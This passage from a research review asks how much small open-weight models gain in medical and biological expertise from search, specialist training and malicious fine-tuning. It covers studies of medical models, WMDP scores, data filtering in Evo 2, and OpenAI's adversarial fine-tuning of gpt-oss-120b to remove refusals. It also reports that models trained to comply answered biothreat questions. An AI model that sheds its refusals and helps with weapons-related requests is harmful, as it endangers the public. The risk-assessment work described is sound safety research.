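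*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found a smaller role for the model's own knowledge. Most new words in the agents' queries came from the conversation or from earlier results, and only a small share came from what the model already knew. This study traced individual words, while the other traced the idea behind a whole query. In both, the model's own contribution grew as a search went on, so a knowledge deficit may matter more in longer searches.

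*WebExpert* (2026) gave an agent records of expert experience before it wrote its queries. Scores on three difficult tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, rose by 1.5 to 3.6 points. If a lack of expertise in writing queries were the main obstacle, one would expect a larger gain, although these records are probably a poor substitute for knowing a field.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on 830 questions. The agents almost never succeeded without finding the right documents. Where they disagreed, the agents that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average than the others and found far more of those documents. Prior knowledge of the subject could explain this, but so could better search skills, and the paper acknowledges that its data cannot separate the two.

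Training may matter as much as knowledge. *Search From the Start* (2026) taught models to search during their original training instead of afterwards. These models answered knowledge questions better than others trained with the same amount of computation. Ordinary models that practised searching later did not fully catch up, especially the smaller ones. The paper suggests that searching compensates for how little a small model can store. If so, small models did poorly in the medical studies partly because they had too little practice at searching, which developers could correct.

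None of these studies makes the comparison that Casper and colleagues asked for. That would take two models of the same size, trained the same way except that one model's data left out a harmless subject such as medicine, as in Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments. Both would need the same search tool and better reasoning than the models in those experiments had. Researchers could then have each model answer from the documents the other had found. If the filtered model caught up when it used the other model's documents, its weakness would be in searching. If it still lagged, its weakness would be in judging and combining what it read, which better search tools would not fix.

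### What a person could find alone

Even if small models turn out to search well, a sceptic can object that a person could find anything a model finds on the web. The model would then add nothing to the risk, however well it scores with retrieval. O'Brien and colleagues relied on this argument in 2025, before O'Brien changed his mind.

The objection is convincing when a single document answers the question. GPT-3.5 gained 31 points on PubMedQA because MedRAG gave it abstracts that were directly relevant to the questions. Anyone who could find and understand the same abstracts would have gained as much without a model.

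It is less convincing when the hard part is understanding the sources. The grandson in the amlodipine example can open every page the model can, but he doesn't know the term "peripheral oedema", can't tell which trial matches his grandmother's dose, and may never connect the cause of the swelling with the way water tablets work. A model that did those things for him would really help him, even though each fact was public. An expert would need this help less, except to save time.

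How much a small model helps in this way depends on how reliably it reads the sources it retrieves. In Kim and colleagues' study, only 38.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with retrieval were free of factual errors, slightly fewer than without it. A beginner who trusted those answers might do worse than one who read the sources. But that model and most of the other small models in these comparisons date from 2024, and newer ones of similar size reason much better. The results are therefore weak evidence that a small model released in 2026 would read as badly.

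There is also little evidence about the human side of this comparison. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) analysed how agents revise their queries, but found no public data for comparing agents' search sessions with people's. *LiveBrowseComp* measured human effort, but only to check that its questions were no harder than the older ones.

A randomised trial on harmless questions could show whether the objection or the reply is right. Researchers would give beginners a search engine alone, with a small model, or with a large model, and ask them questions that no single source answers. They would measure accuracy and time, and include some experts to see whether the models help less when people already know the subject. If beginners with the small model did no better than those with only the search engine, the objection would hold for that model. If they did better, the model's reading would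 count as uplift, and the gap between them and the large-model group would show how much the small model's size still limited it.

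## Small models trained on scientific text and biological sequences

The owner of an open-weight model can train it on a field's material until it remembers the facts, whereas a model that relies on a search tool must retrieve documents for every question. Most of the published attempts come from medicine and the natural sciences. They show roughly how much expertise a small model gains from ordinary specialist training, but none of their developers tried to make a model as dangerous as possible, whereas OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss-120b.

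Developers use two main kinds of training to specialize a model. In continued pretraining, the model keeps predicting the next word, as it did in its original training, but on text from one field, such as medical textbooks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from questions or requests paired with good answers, such as exam questions with worked answers. Supervised fine-tuning needs much less text, and developers use it mainly to teach a model how to answer. It can also teach facts, but not easily.

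### How a finished model learns new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the standard experiment on this question in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted questions about people, places and books by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them, counting a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

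The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. Its test score peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorised every example, but it hallucinated more, giving false answers to questions it could previously answer. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test at its best and 25.8% at the end of training. On the test facts that the original model had known best, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

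Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula described the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Suppose half of the examples are known and half are unknown. When the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the result drops to 36.4%.

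Later work shows that a model can learn new facts while avoiding most of the errors this causes elsewhere, so those errors may do little to limit misuse. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first reproduced the effect in small open-weight models. Qwen2.5 1.5B learned about 95% of 8,000 new facts, while its accuracy on old facts outside the training set fell from 93% to 78%. When they added a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier answers, the drop in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

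They also tested whether the model forgot old facts because it had run out of capacity. Forgetting grew steeply with the number of new facts when those facts concerned invented names that resembled real ones, but the model forgot almost nothing when they concerned random strings of characters, even with a million new facts. A lack of capacity would have caused forgetting in both cases, so interference between similar facts is the more likely cause. This agrees with the earlier estimate that a small model has room for one specialist field. It also suggests that expert vocabulary is hard to learn because many of its terms look alike.

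These experiments may understate the harm to a model that has had little previous training in a field. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that even a small amount of new material can markedly increase hallucination when an entire type of knowledge is new to the model.

Facts learned this way are also less flexible than facts in a prompt. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises research in which models trained that "A is B" did not learn that "B is A". A model trained on the sentence "woad yields a blue dye called indigo" may be unable to name woad when asked which plant indigo comes from. A model that reads the same sentence in a retrieved document is much more likely to answer correctly.

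*Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning "a poor vehicle for injecting new knowledge", because models need to see a lot of evidence for each fact and fine-tuning datasets are comparatively small. Continued pretraining avoids this problem by using far more text.

### Five billion words of German medicine

In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) in Germany measured how much training on that text helps. They selected 7.3 million medical documents, about 5.1 billion words, from a large scrape of the German web. They trained three models on them, then blended each with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. The table gives average accuracy on four German medical exams.

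| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 65.3 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 74.9 | 3.0 |

Both small models gained more than the large one, whose 3-point gain could be due to chance. The specialised Qwen model's average gap to the general 24-billion-parameter model shrank by about half, from 12.9 points to 6.7. The gap shrank less on the German version of MedQA, the licensing-exam set, from 18.6 points to 14.6.

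Some of the gain may also come from practice in German, since these models were trained on much more English. The group compared the medical text with unfiltered text and concluded that selecting medical text had a separate benefit. Even so, German medicine is a favourable case for continued pretraining, because a general model has probably been trained on less medical text in German than in English.

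In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, the same group (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters at 18 points during the same kind of training. At each point they gave the models the exams and also had GPT-5-mini compare the models' free answers to medical questions with answers from the original, unspecialised model. The free answers had made 90% of their total improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam scores.

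GPT-5-mini also scored the answers on separate qualities. Clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early in training, while factual accuracy kept improving to the end. So for part of training, a model's answers sound more like a doctor's and would convince a beginner more than the original model's, but are only slightly more reliable. The evidence for this lag is suggestive at best, since only six models could be compared directly and no doctor checked the answers.

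Exam accuracy after training still depended mainly on model size, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored slightly lower than it had before training. Doll and colleagues advise developers whose priority is factual precision not to rely on continued pretraining alone, and suggest adding retrieval from curated medical sources.

### MedGemma and its base models

Google has the resources to train a specialized model well. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes its medical versions of Gemma 3, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, and gives their results alongside those of the general model they started from. For text, the models were trained on a larger model's answers to medical questions, not on medical literature. The questions were practice questions from several medical exams and about 200,000 others in the same style.

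| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7 | 64.4 | 74.9 | 87.7 |
| MedMCQA | 45.4 | 55.7 | 62.6 | 74.2 |
| PubMedQA | 68.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MMLU college biology | 77.8 | 70.8 | 93.8 | 96.5 |
| MMLU virology | 42.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 25.7 |

Medical training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 13.7 points on MedQA, whose practice questions were in the training data, but by only 2.6 points on MedXpertQA, which Google kept out of training. The gap between the general 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models was also much smaller on MedXpertQA, at 4.1 points compared with 24.2 on MedQA. Medical training therefore closed roughly 60% of the gap on both tests. The small model seems to have learned some medicine that carries over to unfamiliar questions, but not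 enough to answer many of them.

Medical training widened the gap between the two sizes on that unfamiliar test, MedXpertQA, from 4.1 points to 11.5. The larger model gained 10 points, some of which may be due to extra computation. Google let the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma use more of it per answer on most of the exams in the table, and may have done so here too.

The small model gained 10 points on the virology questions, the result an assessor of biological risk would probably look at first. The gain is less alarming than it looks because these questions hardly separate an expert model from a mediocre one. OpenAI's o3, which scored 54.6% on MedXpertQA, got only 56.0% on them. The small model's score on college biology fell, though that test is short and the drop may be due to chance.

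Google also had the models play a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Both 4-billion-parameter versions had trouble following the instructions, and medical training did not fix this. If a small model struggles to carry out tasks with many steps, teaching it more facts will not solve that problem.

Outside tests have produced less favorable results than Google's. Buskila compared the same two 4-billion-parameter models on MedQA-style questions and found a gain of about 7 points, half of what Google reported. *PeruMedQA* (2025) trained MedGemma 4B further on Peruvian medical exams. This improved the model's scores, but it beat the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma on only three tests, by one or two points each.

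Newer general models can also outperform specialized ones. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the updated 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 69.1% on MedQA, while Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same nominal size, scored 76.8%. Qwen's lead may come from better reasoning rather than more medical knowledge, but an assessor who examined only models labeled as medical would still miss the higher-scoring one.

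### Medical models that barely beat their own originals

The medical models that came before MedGemma performed worse than their developers claimed. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared each of ten medical language models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general model it was adapted from. Three of the seven publications that presented these medical models had not made this comparison, and none had checked whether the improvement could be due to chance.

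Models are sensitive to how a question is worded, so a prompt that suits the medical version may not suit the original. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose the best prompt for each model separately. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better than their originals in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. When the team fine-tuned both versions on each exam's own practice questions, the medical models scored higher on medical knowledge by an average of only 1.6 points.

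Jeong and colleagues suspect that the general models had already been trained on much of the same medical text. Many of the medical models were trained on open biomedical papers, which developers of general models can also collect. This explanation fits the better results in German, since the general models had been trained on less German text. It also makes the finding less reassuring about misuse. Training on a subject adds more to a model's knowledge if a developer had filtered that subject out, or if it was too obscure for a small model to have learned.

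Fine-tuning a model on a specialty can raise its scores without teaching it that specialty. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one of six medical specialties at a time and tested each version on all six. No version scored highest in its own specialty. The highest cardiology score, 69.9%, came from the model trained on neurology. The training had apparently improved a more general skill, such as answering exam questions.

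Comparisons of medical and general models from 2025 and 2026 disagree, partly because they test different things. *Medmarks* (2026) evaluated six recent medical models, including MedGemma, and found that they mostly beat the general models they were built on. The exception was Baichuan-M3, which trailed its general counterpart, Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking, by a negligible margin, 0.598 to 0.603 in average win rate. *BRIDGE* (2025) ranked 95 models on real clinical text and found no general advantage for medical ones. The best medical model, MedGemma 27B, came 14th, though it beat several larger general models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) had models judge the quality of biomedical articles given the full text, and found a significant difference in only one pair of general and specialised models.

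Specialist training seems to help most with exam questions a model must answer from memory, and least when the material is in the prompt. There are exceptions, such as the textbook study in which medically trained models made better use of retrieved passages. But if the pattern holds, training and retrieval partly substitute for each other, and someone who has the right documents gains little by also training the model on them.

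Prediction is different from recall, and a model can predict a drug's properties well without being able to teach pharmacology. Google's *TxGemma* (2025) is a family of Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on drug-development data. Its developers report that it matches or beats leading general and specialised models on many tasks in that field.

### Science models with low scores on WMDP

None of these medical comparisons covers hazardous knowledge. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) tested seven models, four of them specialised in science, on the WMDP questions. Two of the specialists, Darwin1.5-7B and FORGE-L, scored lowest. Darwin1.5-7B is a materials science and chemistry model whose training material includes six million papers. FORGE-L has 25.6 billion parameters and was trained on more than 200 million scientific articles.

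Herron and colleagues ran most of the models twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with two. They ran o4-mini and Claude only without examples. The first column of scores is for SciQ, a set of harmless multiple-choice science questions, and gives the two-example score for every model except those two.

| Model | SciQ | WMDP-Bio, no examples | WMDP-Bio, two examples | WMDP-Chem, no examples | WMDP-Chem, two examples |
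|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (general) | 97.1 | 87.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general) | 98.3 | 83.7 | – | 69.4 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout, 109 billion (general) | 96.7 | 65.7 | 81.6 | 49.8 | 65.7 |
| Galactica, 120 billion (science) | 79.7 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 40.8 |
| SciGLM, 6 billion (science) | 89.4 | 47.9 | 61.4 | 38.7 | 43.4 |
| Darwin1.5, 7 billion (science) | 64.4 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 27.0 |
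| FORGE-L, 25.6 billion (science) | 26.2 | 11.7 | 26.9 | 13.1 | 24.2 |

Calling a model scientific evidently does not mean it has hazardous knowledge, at least as WMDP measures it. Every general model did better than every science model on both subjects when it was given examples or did not need them. Herron and colleagues take the low scores of Darwin and FORGE-L as a sign of "reduced potential for misuse".

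Weak general ability is a better explanation. FORGE-L got only 11.7% of the biology questions right without examples. Guessing on more than a thousand questions would have scored about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. With two examples to copy, it scored about as well as guessing. Llama 4 Scout also had trouble with the format. It scored 31.4% on SciQ without examples and 96.7% with two, which are too few to teach it school science.

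The seven models rank in almost the same order on SciQ as on WMDP biology, using few-shot results where available. Only two pairs of adjacent models swap places. Models that do well on an easy science quiz also tend to do well on WMDP, regardless of what text they were trained on. Darwin's chemistry score is close to chance despite its training in chemistry. Its biology score is higher, at 42.5%, but still below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues obtained by always picking the longest answer.

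FORGE-L may also know more than these scores suggest. Herron and colleagues had the models write open-ended answers to science questions, which GPT-4o marked on a scale from 0 to 1. In biology, FORGE-L scored 0.48, well below Claude's 0.79 but above the other three science models, which scored between 0.30 and 0.33. It also led the science models in chemistry, so the model with the lowest WMDP score of the four wrote the best answers. An assessor who saw only the multiple-choice result might have cleared FORGE-L because they underestimated its knowledge.

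FORGE-L also did not reliably refuse harmful requests. When Herron and colleagues tested it on requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, they counted about 70% of its responses as harmful, compared with 92% for SciGLM. The test measures whether a model will answer, not whether its answers are correct, so it doesn't show how useful either model would be. But the results show that science models may have fewer safeguards than general ones, which makes their lack of knowledge matter more.

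Some scores in *SciTrust 2.0* are hard to believe. Darwin scores 54.3% on GPQA Diamond without examples, higher than Claude, but only 12.6% with two examples. The broad ordering of the models is reliable enough, but individual scores for the weaker models are not very reliable.

Researchers reported in January 2026 that training open models on harmless chemistry material can improve their performance on hazardous chemistry tasks, so using harmless training material does not guarantee a safe model.

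### Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of human language. It predicts how a sequence continues, much as a language model predicts the next word. It cannot explain a paper or answer an exam question, so a low score on WMDP would not show that it lacks biological knowledge. That knowledge consists of regularities in sequences, and a user needs training in biology to interpret the output.

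The developers of Evo 2 left some viral data out of its training as a precaution. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) created BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well such precautions hold up. They found that some of the missing ability could be recovered, in some cases quickly, and that some may have survived the filtering. They conclude that leaving data out is not enough on its own.

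Filtering worked less well here than O'Brien's team reported for language models, and the result is closer to what Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models. A plausible reason is that living things have much in common, so a sequence model may be able to use the data its developers left in to infer part of what they withheld.

Scale, the AI company that took part in the study, describes Evo 2's predictions as real but too weak and unreliable for anyone to turn easily into a weapon today. Recovering that ability therefore gives a misuser little. The same result would be much more serious for later sequence models if they predict well and filtering protects them no better.

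Parameter count is a poor guide to what a model like this can do. The version of Evo 2 that the team tested has 7 billion parameters, about as many as the filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues, but the argument that small models lack expert facts applies to facts expressed in words. A beginner would probably find a sequence model less useful than a chatbot of the same size. A trained biologist needs a chatbot's explanations less and might get more from a sequence model's predictions, so an assessment of sequence models has to assume a trained user rather than a beginner.

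## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b

In the summer of 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to try to make it as capable as possible of helping with a biological attack, and then measured how capable it had become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release the copy.

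### Why OpenAI tested a worsened model

Developers had often judged the danger of an open-weight model by how many unsafe requests it refused. Wallace and colleagues cite reports on early Gemma and Llama models as examples. They object that these tests cover only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker can change.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored about zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned copy beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. Agarwal and colleagues report that copies trained only to comply could also answer these questions, so the released model's score did not measure what it knew.

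OpenAI made one version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and did no worse on general science questions. It trained another version further with a web browser and specialist biology data. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

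This is a demanding test. A million dollars is 20,000 times the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimated for one of the training runs against O'Brien's filtered models. It is also about a quarter of what gpt-oss-120b's original training cost, which comes to $4.2 million for 2.1 million chip-hours at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. The imagined attacker therefore falls short of OpenAI more in expertise than in money.

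According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the AI policy research institute GovAI, retraining a biological model on data its developers withheld has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents could now supply some of that skill, so more people may fit OpenAI's description than in 2025.

### What "High" means

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's study used written tests, most of them on harmless material, to judge whether such help was likely, and no novices took part.

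OpenAI had two earlier models as reference points. In July 2025 it had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High, and it had judged o3, an earlier reasoning model, to be below that threshold. If even the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed below o3, OpenAI could argue that the model was also below High. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

### Good at written answers, poor at finding faults

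OpenAI ran four tests of its own. One is a multiple-choice test on details that people usually learn by working in the field or asking those who do. Another consists of the long written questions about biological threats. In ProtocolQA, the model must correct a serious error in a published laboratory procedure, given a description of the procedure and the failed result. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with procedures that scientists had used themselves and never put online, and correcting its errors depends more on practical experience.

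The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts, o3 and three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). An 80th-percentile score equals or exceeds the scores of four fifths of the experts.

| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
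| Long written questions | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any |
| ProtocolQA | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. Agarwal and colleagues tested the release version and ranked o3 first on three of the four tests that both groups used. They give no ranking for the fourth, the long written questions.

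The fine-tuned model wrote good answers about biology but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. On the advice of outside reviewers, OpenAI had added training aimed at this weakness, but the model still fell short on ProtocolQA. It also cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory, where people often diagnose a problem by looking at it.

Taking the most common answer from several attempts did not improve the model's scores on the tacit-knowledge test. Such voting corrects occasional errors, so this result suggests that the model made the same mistakes each time. It may have lacked the relevant facts, but it could equally have had a consistent misconception.

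OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training. The comparison with o3 on OpenAI's own tests supports that conclusion, but the margins are uncertain because some of the tests are short. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has 52 scored questions, so each is worth about 2 percentage points, and the experts' 36.4% corresponds to 19 correct answers.

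### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also asked SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, to assess the model. SecureBio's four written tests cover practical virology, molecular biology, work with particular pathogens, and expertise that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

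That lead is small for tests of this length. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 47.4% on SecureBio's molecular biology test, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. An average over four tests is more precise than a single score, but SecureBio was unsure how well its browsing set-up suited DeepSeek's model. The lead may be real, but it is too uncertain to show that gpt-oss was a substantial advance.

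Human experts scored 33.0% on the same molecular biology test, so the released model beat them without any malicious fine-tuning. The test favours a language model's breadth of knowledge, so the higher score does not show that the model was a better molecular biologist. SecureBio's questions require selecting every correct option and often concern narrow specialisms, and a single expert is unlikely to know them all. The model's breadth would not give it the same advantage in one person's laboratory.

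The SecureBio scores are less reassuring than OpenAI's internal tests, where o3 was usually ahead. However, SecureBio also set longer design tasks and tasks for agents, and had specialists question the model directly. Overall, it judged that the fine-tuned model remained below o3 in reliability and depth. This is consistent with the troubleshooting results, since a model can know as much as another and still be worse at applying that knowledge over many steps.

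### Where the improvement came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a browser. Their cybersecurity experiment supports this explanation, because the original model never refused in that domain, browsing rarely helped, and further training hardly raised the scores.

Neither change puts new facts into the model's parameters. OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. This can teach a model to use its knowledge more effectively, but it is an inefficient way to teach many obscure facts.

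OpenAI did not try continued pretraining on biology text, the method that raised small models' scores on German medical exams. The study is therefore much better evidence about what an attacker gains when a model complies with requests and can retrieve information than about how far training can fill gaps in a model's knowledge. The "worst case" is the most capable model OpenAI produced with the methods it chose, and other methods might produce a more capable one.

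### Half the biology text and no visible loss

OpenAI filtered CBRN material out of the training text for gpt-oss and also cut several collections of ordinary biology text by about half. To test whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores in general science and mathematics. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology because OpenAI had not halved its biology text. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse requests, as they had done with gpt-oss, the two models did about equally well.

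O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear loss of knowledge when they filtered biology out of the training data for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The simplest explanation for the difference is that they removed more text. They tried to remove nearly every relevant document, whereas half of the biology text still contains most important facts many times over.

Earlier results give a rough idea of how little a model should lose from halving. In the study of rare facts by Kandpal and colleagues, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of relevant documents went from ten to ten thousand. That is three tenfold steps, or about 10 points for each. If the same rate applied here, halving the number of documents would cost

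log₁₀(2) × 10 ≈ 3 points.

Wallace and colleagues report margins of error of several points on some tests, so they could easily have missed a loss of this size. The calculation is crude, because BLOOM was a weaker model and the questions were general trivia.

The comparison also lacks a proper control, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in size, training and much else, whereas O'Brien's models differed only in their training text. OpenAI may have used its CBRN filter for o4-mini too, but Wallace and colleagues don't say. If it did, neither model was trained on the most hazardous text, and the comparison shows only the effect of halving the rest.

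The type of test probably matters too. According to Agarwal and colleagues, o4-mini answered 23.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly and gpt-oss-120b only 16.8%. If the biology tests had depended mainly on factual recall, o4-mini should have been ahead on them too, whatever biology text each model was trained on. It wasn't, which suggests that the tests depended more on reasoning than on recall. O'Brien's filtered models also did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when given a relevant passage, so any use of a browser in OpenAI's comparison would have hidden part of the loss from filtering.

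Wallace and colleagues suggest that, because halving the text made so little difference, attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. This may be true of ordinary biology, which the model has already trained on extensively, but not necessarily of the text that the CBRN filter removed altogether. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge of the world, and that putting the filtered documents back might add more than their reinforcement learning did. Nobody has published a test of this on gpt-oss, so the filter's value remains unknown.

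### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check its method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

OpenAI asked METR to suggest improvements to the study that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, but did not ask whether to release the model. METR first saw an early draft of the paper with preliminary results for a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving METR's advice. METR could therefore influence the study, but its recommendations are not an endorsement of the final results.

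METR made 17 of the recommendations and considered six urgent. It counts five of the six as implemented. OpenAI added training that was more like ProtocolQA and reran all the models on a corrected version of that test, because the earlier version had overstated their performance. It also described the assumed attacker more clearly, reported how the models performed once they stopped refusing, and tested whether more attempts at each question helped. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight.

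METR considers the sixth urgent recommendation, on the criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI has not published the scores a model would need to reach. It described its decision as a "holistic process" that takes into account test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

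This omission weakens the argument based on o3 more than uncertainty about any individual score does. METR notes that o3 was close to the threshold and had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so its result may have mattered a great deal. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

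Keeping the test was reasonable because a novice who can't find out why an experiment failed is unlikely to finish it. But without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the fine-tuned model was far from the High threshold or a few ProtocolQA answers away from it. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so five more correct answers would raise a score by almost 5 percentage points.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. According to METR, this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on the thresholds. METR's criticism of the thresholds remained in the approved account, which is some evidence that it could speak freely on the main point, but readers can't see what changed between the draft and the published paper.

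### From the larger model to the smaller one

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b. It therefore relied on the rule Google used for Gemma 3, that a test of a stronger model can also clear a weaker one. The rule is better justified here than it was for Gemma 3 because the two gpt-oss models belong to one family, OpenAI named the stronger model and tested it without its safeguards, and the smaller model has much less factual knowledge and is worse at using tools. With the same training, gpt-oss-20b would very probably have scored lower.

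The small model's limited capability does not limit how many people can use it. Its main advantages are that it is easier to fine-tune and run, and Wallace and colleagues list both among the factors their scores leave out. An attacker with a million dollars would have little reason to choose gpt-oss-20b, but someone with a home computer might have no alternative, at least for work they wanted to hide from any provider.

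That person would not have to do the training, either. METR points out that OpenAI's assumptions exclude cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and publishing the result for others to build on. The start-up could have legitimate aims. If the model were small, anyone with a suitable graphics card could then run the improved version. At two dollars a chip-hour, the original training of gpt-oss-20b cost a little over $400,000, so a company could afford even very extensive retraining.

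The result also does not apply to small models from other developers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B has since scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, with a fraction of its parameters. Qwen's knowledge of obscure biology is probably still worse, but the improvement in OpenAI's experiment came mainly from making the model comply and letting it browse, and a small model that reasons well could benefit from both. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High capability.

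### Marginal risk against a moving baseline

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could not withdraw the model after release. Wallace and colleagues found that, on most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. They concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much.

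OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. This makes its conclusion about marginal risk more secure, since the rivals would probably have scored higher with the same treatment and gpt-oss would have added even less. But it also means OpenAI did not find out whether those models, which anyone could already download, would stay below High in the worst case, as gpt-oss did.

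The conclusion also depended on timing, since the same model would have looked like a larger advance a few weeks earlier. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found somewhat weaker than the fine-tuned model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the assessment and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, performed well enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out.

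*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states in its 2025 abstract that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead states that the results led OpenAI to believe that the net new harm from the release was limited. The revision replaces a statement about the company's decision with a claim about harm, which is only as reliable as the comparison with the open models of mid-2025.

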